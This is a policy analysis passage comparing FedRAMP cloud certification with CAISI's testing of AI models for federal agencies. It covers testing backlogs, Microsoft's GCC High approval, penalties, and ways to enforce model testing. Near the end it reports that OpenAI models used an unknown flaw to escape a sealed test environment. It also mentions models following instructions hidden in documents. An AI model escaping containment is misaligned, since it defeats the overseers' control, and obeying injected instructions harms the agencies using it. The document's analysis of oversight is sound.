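Demand for 20x is growing. FedRAMP received nearly 30 requests for new 20x listings in July 2026. Many of the companies behind the nearly 100 products that Will counted in November may still be preparing their evidence, so not all of those products are waiting for FedRAMP. If they all applied at once, FedRAMP would need about eight months to review them at its fiscal 2025 pace.

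Early reviews at the entry level were quick. Files.com obtained a Class A certification 23 days after applications opened (*Files.com Is Now FedRAMP Certified*, 2026). Perplexity's two months for Class C exceeded FedRAMP's 30-day goal, although Perplexity may not have applied on the first day.

Difficulty finding and keeping staff is the main threat to these times. FedRAMP called it the program's "single biggest risk" in September 2025, when it had nearly ten full-time vacancies and the government had frozen hiring. Its main technical support contract was also due to be rebid at the end of fiscal 2026, with no guarantee that the same people would stay.

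FedRAMP has since tried less usual ways to find staff. In March 2026, it invited applications to a new FedRAMP Cybersecurity Service, which MeriTalk described as a way to hire security engineers. By July, former fellows of the U.S. Digital Corps, a program for early-career technologists, made up a significant part of FedRAMP's federal team. CAISI might find it harder to recruit in these ways for its most difficult tests, which need people with rare skills whom AI developers also want to hire.

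### A hypothetical queue of AI models

If six developers each released five advanced models a year, CAISI would have 30 models to test annually. Six is the number of developers that promised the White House they would hire auditors, and five models a year was roughly OpenAI's pace for federal customers in 2026.

Tillipman counts more than 40 CAISI assessments by May 2026. That is about 23 a year if the count starts in August 2024, when CAISI's predecessor signed its first testing agreements with developers.

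At these rates, the queue would grow by seven models a year. After eight months, a new model would wait longer for testing than the roughly ten weeks its developer takes to replace it. After a year, the wait would be nearly four months.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Models to test per year | Tests CAISI can finish | Waiting after one year | Wait for the next model |
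|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 23 | 7 | Nearly 4 months |
| Four releases per developer | 24 | 23 | 1 | About 2 weeks |
| Eight developers | 40 | 23 | 17 | About 9 months |
| Each test takes twice as much work | 30 | 11 or 12 | 18 or 19 | About 19 months |
| Separate tests of each model in three cloud services | 90 | 23 | 67 | Almost 3 years |
| Only two major releases per developer | 12 | 23 | None | No lasting queue |

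The results change so much because the queue depends on the difference between two similar numbers, 30 and 23. If each developer released one fewer model, the backlog would almost disappear. Both numbers could easily be wrong by a quarter, so CAISI might have no backlog or a serious one.

The fifth row supports leaving the testing of each service to private firms, because CAISI would fall years behind on the services even if it kept up with the models.

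CAISI could also have delays without a permanent backlog. At 23 tests a year, it finishes one about every 16 days. If four developers released models in the same week, the last result would arrive about nine weeks later, whether CAISI tested the models one after another or all at once. Yearly averages would not show these delays, which could be common if developers rush to respond to each other's releases.

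### Why the 40 assessments are a poor measure of capacity

Assessments vary in how much work they take. A first examination of a new generation of models might cover cyberattacks, biology and chemistry and take many weeks, while a repeat test of a slightly revised model might take a few days. Each could count as one assessment, so it is hard to estimate from a total of 40 how many full examinations CAISI could complete in a year.

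The average also doesn't show whether the pace changed over time. CAISI may have worked faster in 2026 than in 2024 because it had tools and experience from earlier tests. But newer models can work alone on longer tasks, so testing them thoroughly may take longer.

CAISI may also have had spare capacity, since it could only assess the models that developers offered. Low demand can limit output, as it did at FedRAMP. It approved more than 80 services from February to May 2025 but only about ten a month in June and July, when it had few packages left to review.

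But a required test would probably take more work than a voluntary one. If a developer could lose its federal sales over a bad result, it might dispute the method and ask for a second test. CAISI would have to document its findings more carefully and be ready to defend them. This makes the table's fourth row more plausible than it may look.

### How well does the comparison hold?

Companies decide how much work FedRAMP and CAISI receive, but Congress and the administration decide how many people are available to do it. A testing requirement that draws many companies could therefore overwhelm the office that carries it out.

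CAISI deals with few companies, so it could keep a team familiar with each major developer. It could agree on access and equipment once, start work before a release, and reuse much of its preparation for the next version. No model would need an agency sponsor, so there would be no hidden queue of companies looking for one.

But FedRAMP's quickest remedy, doing less checking itself, would be much riskier for CAISI. FedRAMP could do this because an accredited assessor and an agency had already examined each product. CAISI would often be the only independent tester of a model's dangerous abilities, so nobody else would make up for the tests it cut.

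CAISI could check the developer's own test reports instead of testing the model. This would be much faster and would resemble what FedRAMP does now, but CAISI would then depend on how hard the developer had tried to find problems. If the developer's test was weak, even an accurate report of it could look very much like evidence that the model is safe.

Automation would help less with model testing than with cloud security, because specialists still have to study surprising results and improve the tools the model uses. AI agents may take over more of this work, and CAISI's capacity could then grow quickly. CAISI would still need people to check that the agents had tested the model properly.

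Models would also go out of date while they waited in the queue. A cloud service that had waited 18 months for FedRAMP was still worth reviewing, but there is little reason to test Larkspur 1 once agencies have moved to Larkspur 3. CAISI could keep its queue short by dropping old versions, but in the starting case it would then test only 23 of the year's 30 models.

The length of the queue would therefore be a misleading measure of success. CAISI could report that no model had waited more than a month, even though nearly a quarter had never been tested. Congress would learn more from the share of models that CAISI tested before federal employees began using them.

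### What could the government do about a full queue?

The most obvious response is to hire more testers. In the starting case, CAISI would have to finish 30 percent more tests to keep pace, and it would need spare capacity for busy months. Hiring would preserve test quality, but it depends on steady funding. FedRAMP lost a temporary source of money and then half its remaining budget within about a year. A six-week shutdown like the one in 2025 would add three or four models to CAISI's queue.

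Congress could make developers pay a fixed fee for each test, so that CAISI's income would grow with the number of tests. Since developers could not choose another tester, the fee would not create the same conflict of interest as payments to FedRAMP's assessors. CAISI would still need permission to spend the money and hire people, and FedRAMP's vacancies show that having a budget does not guarantee that positions are filled.

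A deadline with automatic release, as in OpenAI's proposal, would protect developers and agencies from long waits, but it would not add testing capacity. With a 30-day limit and four releases in one week, CAISI could finish only one test in time if it tested the models one after another, and none if it divided its staff equally among them.

Developers would also have an incentive to release models when CAISI was busy. By contrast, a company does not automatically receive a certification when FedRAMP misses its 30-day goal. Automatic release is reasonable for tests of ordinary accuracy, which agencies can repeat themselves, but much harder to defend for a model that may be able to carry out serious cyberattacks.

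Sampling would let CAISI test some models thoroughly and give the others a brief check. If a brief check takes a tenth of the work of a full test, checking all 30 models would take as much work as three full tests and leave enough capacity to test 20 of them fully. If only one model were dangerous, choosing the 20 at random would leave it out one time in three. CAISI would do better to choose the models whose brief checks gave the most worrying results.

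CAISI could still randomly select a few models that had passed the brief check and test them fully, to find out how often the check missed something. A developer would also have less reason to train a model to do well only on the brief check if the model might face a full test.

Limiting full tests to major changes would save the most work. If each developer had two major releases a year, CAISI would need to run only 12 full tests a year, about half as many as it has been completing. FedRAMP lets companies classify their own changes, but a developer facing a long test would have good reason to call its new model a minor update. CAISI should therefore decide itself which changes are major, using the results of the brief check.

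These last two methods work well together. CAISI could briefly check all 30 models, then fully test the 12 major releases and perhaps three others whose brief checks looked worrying. That would take the equivalent of 18 full tests, leaving about a fifth of its capacity for busy months and disputed results. The plan depends on the brief check using little capacity and being good at detecting new dangers, and on CAISI's past assessments having been close to full tests. If a budget cut halved CAISI's capacity (FedRAMP lost half its money in 2025), it could complete only 11 or 12 full tests a year and the queue would return.

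## Does the requirement hold when agencies already want the product?

In December 2024, FedRAMP approved a Microsoft product even though its reviewers said they could not judge the product's security. One reason they gave for the approval was that agencies were already using it. A requirement to test AI models could face the same problem, since ChatGPT is already widely available in government.

### Microsoft's GCC High

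GCC High is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. It includes email, Teams and many other services. Dudley and Burke reconstructed FedRAMP's review of it from internal documents and interviews with people involved.

The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020 and soon used it throughout the department. The approval also put GCC High on the FedRAMP Marketplace as "In Process," and other agencies took the department's decision as a sign that the product met federal standards.

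FedRAMP's review began that April. The reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved between servers in each service and where Microsoft encrypted it. Microsoft said this was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where encryption and decryption took place. FedRAMP then supplied a template, but the diagrams Microsoft sent back still lacked the necessary detail. "We never got past Exchange," one former reviewer said. According to members of the team, Amazon and Google routinely provided this information.

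John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with the government, called the requests a "rock fetching exercise" and said there was no standard for the drawings. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company had found other ways to share the information. The complaint about standards is partly valid, although FedRAMP's template should have addressed much of it.

In the summer of 2023, Chinese state-sponsored hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had authorized, and stole emails from the commerce secretary and other senior officials. The White House asked FedRAMP for a briefing. Brian Conrad, then the program's acting director, came away believing that the White House would support him if he was firm with Microsoft. Conrad ended the review that October, after 480 hours and 18 technical sessions. Microsoft would have to start over if it still wanted authorization.

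The Justice Department kept using GCC High. At a December 2023 meeting, its chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, who had approved the product in 2020, sided with Microsoft. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the department and the outside assessor. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says the hiring had "absolutely no connection" to the GCC High decisions. Rogers stands by the department's evaluation.

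Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and soon restarted the review with a new team. The team set aside the dispute over diagrams and looked at other evidence. It finished reviewing only two services, Exchange Online and Teams, but found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for security flaws and how promptly it fixed them. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture."

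Even so, the team favored approval. Its summary said that refusing "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H" and that approval with continued government oversight was a "better value." FedRAMP authorized the product on December 26, 2024, and attached a report that listed the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks and urged agencies to question Microsoft directly.

Microsoft said it had never received the team's critical findings and had since met the approval's conditions. GSA told the reporters that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. The approval is hard to defend even by that standard, because the reviewers' main complaint was missing information.

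Justice Department officials learned only in 2025, from ProPublica's reporting, that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain the department's cloud systems. The department barred foreign citizens from such work. The written security plan for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers. Microsoft said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020. It has ended the practice.

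### Why refusal became so costly

If FedRAMP had refused GCC High in early 2020, the decision would have hurt mainly Microsoft and the Justice Department. By the summer of 2024, the product had spread to other agencies and to defense contractors such as Boeing. The Pentagon required contractors to use cloud products that met FedRAMP's standards, and Microsoft marketed GCC High as meeting them, although FedRAMP had not authorized it. When the review stalled, some contractors feared losing their contracts, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay.

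A refusal at that point could have forced agencies to move their email, files and user accounts to another system and retrain their staff. Those costs would have been immediate and certain, while the benefit of avoiding a breach was uncertain. Officials who had approved the product also had a personal reason to want FedRAMP's approval. Without it, Rogers would have taken much of the blame if hackers broke in.

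The long review made this worse. GCC High gained users throughout the four years and eight months from start to approval, so Microsoft lost few federal sales by answering slowly, whether or not it meant to delay.

Agencies' dependence on GCC High may not fully explain FedRAMP's decision to approve it. FedRAMP was narrowing all its final reviews at about the same time, so it might have approved GCC High even with few users. There was also a reasonable case for approval. The Justice Department thought the cloud was an improvement on its old data centers, and a refusal might have sent some agencies back to weaker systems. But an approval with conditions works only if someone checks that the conditions are met, and FedRAMP lost most of its staff within months.

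### Agencies that skip FedRAMP

In the GCC High case, the Justice Department at least followed FedRAMP's process, but some agencies have used cloud services outside it. GAO reported this in a 2019 audit, eight years after OMB created the program. According to Dudley and Burke, GAO also found around the same time that some agencies' security reviews were poor and that FedRAMP had authorized many of the products anyway.

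FedRAMP's public records cannot show whether agencies comply better today. The Marketplace lists products that have a certification or are seeking one, but it does not record when an agency skips the process. In July 2026, FedRAMP also stopped publishing how many agencies reuse each certification, although it still tracks this internally. To measure evasion, GAO or the inspectors general would have to compare the Marketplace with each agency's list of the software it uses.

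A rule on model testing would be even easier to evade. An auditor can see that an agency is using an uncertified product, but may not be able to tell which version of a model answered an employee's question last month.

### FedRAMP's penalties

FedRAMP has several penalties for companies that break its rules:

| Penalty | What it means for the company | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | FedRAMP announces that the company is not following a rule | Threatened in April against companies that did not respond to an emergency directive |
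| Corrective action plan | The company commits to fixing the problem by a deadline | Required from companies that answered July's email test late |
| Remediation | The Marketplace labels the product "FedRAMP Certified (In Remediation)" | Announced for 10 services in July |
| Revocation | The product loses its certification and its place on the Marketplace | Threatened against the same 10 services |

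The first three let agencies keep using the product. The remediation label also warns new customers, so FedRAMP could have used it to discourage other agencies from adopting GCC High while letting the Justice Department keep it.

The ten services in remediation had not answered any of FedRAMP's messages. Seven were at Class C and three at Class B, and they included products from the large contractors Accenture and CGI. FedRAMP (2026) gave the companies until August 4 to submit a plan and until August 31 to carry it out. It said that if a company missed the first deadline, it would revoke the service's certification without suspending it first.

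It is unclear how many of the ten lost their certification. FedRAMP had issued four more public notices by December 1, but reported no revocations in their titles or summaries. Since July, each product's page has included a dated history of its penalties, but these pages may not show revocations because FedRAMP removes revoked products from the Marketplace.

### Can a rare penalty still change behavior?

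A low number of refusals does not prove that a requirement is weak, because companies may fix problems before they apply or decide not to apply. FedRAMP's email tests offer some evidence that the threat of a penalty works.

FedRAMP created the tests because a 2025 government warning about possibly compromised Cisco devices did not reach many cloud companies, whose security inboxes were badly maintained. The new rules took effect in January 2026, with a grace period until July 1, so only the July test carried an immediate penalty.

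| | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services tested | 635 | 662 |
| Services that answered | 80 percent | 99 percent |
| Services that did not answer | About 127 | 10 |
| Immediate penalty for silence | None | Remediation, then possible revocation |

The number of services that did not reply fell by more than 90 percent in four months. The penalty probably contributed, but it was not the only change. Companies had practiced by the third test, in July. FedRAMP also sent up to five messages to companies that had not replied, searched its records for other contacts and asked agency customers to help reach them.

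FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026) gives another sign that companies act before they face a penalty. During the March test, FedRAMP asked companies about a separate rule on guidance for setting up a product securely. The rule had taken effect eight days earlier and its grace period ran until July, but 91 percent of the companies that responded said they had already met it. That figure is self-reported and excludes the fifth of services that did not respond.

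The GCC High review itself somewhat supports this view. If Amazon and Google routinely supplied the diagrams that Microsoft did not, FedRAMP got what it asked for from most of the largest cloud companies without a refusal.

But these rules were easy to follow. A company can fix an inbox in an afternoon, whereas Microsoft's engineers had struggled for years to map products built on decades-old code. A company facing that much work has more reason to find out whether the government will really refuse its product.

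A harder test will come in March 2027, when FedRAMP plans to start revoking the certifications of services that don't meet its new rules on security flaws. In June, FedRAMP said that most Rev5 services still relied on monthly scans, which would no longer be enough under the new rules. If a tenth of all certified services missed the March deadline, FedRAMP would have to revoke more than 60 certifications or back down.

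In the July speech reported by Nextgov/FCW, Waterman responded to companies that said they lacked the resources to deal within days with a known, exploitable flaw exposed to the internet. "I don't want you in the federal marketplace," the director said of companies that approach security this way. Yet Waterman's office approved GCC High after reviewers had found problems that included slow repair of flaws. The warning is most credible for products that few agencies use.

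### AI models already in daily use

Agencies are quickly becoming dependent on AI, partly because companies offer it so cheaply. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, compared these offers with Microsoft's 2021 pledge of $150 million in technical services and a "free" security upgrade for government customers, and drew the lesson that there is "no such thing as a free lunch." A low price may be good value at first, but by the time it expires, an agency may have built its daily work around the product.

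The attack on Hugging Face was an early case of a serious finding about a model agencies already had. OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment, but the rollout of GPT-5.6 to federal employees continued.

Agencies may still have been able to refuse the models. OpenAI had loosened the models' safeguards for the test, so employees were using a more restricted version, and officials may reasonably have accepted the risk. But the episode shows that an alarming test result will not stop a rollout unless someone has decided in advance what result would stop it.

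The possible testing conditions differ in how much they depend on a willingness to refuse:

| Condition | What the government must be willing to refuse | What it would learn if it never refused |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark for certification | The whole service | The score, if the company still took the test |
| Approval of each model version | The new version | Little, because developers could skip the test |
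| Testing in return for priority | A faster review | Nothing about companies that skipped the test |
| Disclosure of test results | A service whose maker reports nothing | Whatever companies chose to report |
| Tests the government runs itself | Nothing | The result for any model it can use |

A pass mark for certification is the weakest of these for a popular product, because enforcing it could take the whole service away from every agency at once. Withholding priority is much easier, because it would only delay agencies' access.

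A disclosure requirement can give way when agencies want the product, even though no product has to fail. In FedRAMP's dispute with Microsoft, which was about disclosure, the reviewers asked for information, did not get it, and approved the product anyway. An AI developer could likewise spend years discussing what its test report should contain while agencies used its models. FedRAMP could reduce this risk by setting a short deadline and publicly marking the model "no test results supplied" if the developer misses it. Agencies could keep using the model, but the developer would gain nothing by delaying.

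Tests that the government runs itself depend least on the developer. Under GSA's October 2026 contract clause, officials can test a language model without waiting for its developer to write a report. The results could be useful even if no agency stopped using the model. For example, an agency might keep a chatbot for drafting letters but stop it from opening outside documents if a test showed that it followed instructions hidden in them. But officials would still need the developer's cooperation to test a model without its safeguards, and a developer confident of keeping its federal customers might refuse.

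Refusing an AI model can also be less disruptive than refusing GCC High. Suppose a test finds that Larkspur 3 is too capable at cyberattacks. The government could block that version and let agencies keep using Larkspur 2, without moving any files or accounts. This works only while Larkspur still offers the older model, so the contract would have to require the company to keep an approved version available until testers had cleared its replacement. Agencies that already buy models from several companies could also switch to another company's model more easily.

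A court temporarily blocked the order to stop using Anthropic's technology, but the order shows that the government is sometimes willing to cut off a popular AI supplier. It arose from a contract dispute, so it is weak evidence of how officials would respond to a bad test result. It does suggest that senior officials can sometimes refuse a product even when agencies depend on it.

A threat to refuse a model will be most credible before the model is widely used. The Justice Department was already using GCC High when FedRAMP began asking for diagrams, and FedRAMP's current rules let a company add a new model to a certified service before telling agencies. The government could instead limit each major new model to a small pilot until testers had finished. A bad result would disrupt the work of perhaps a few hundred employees, who could go back to the previous version.
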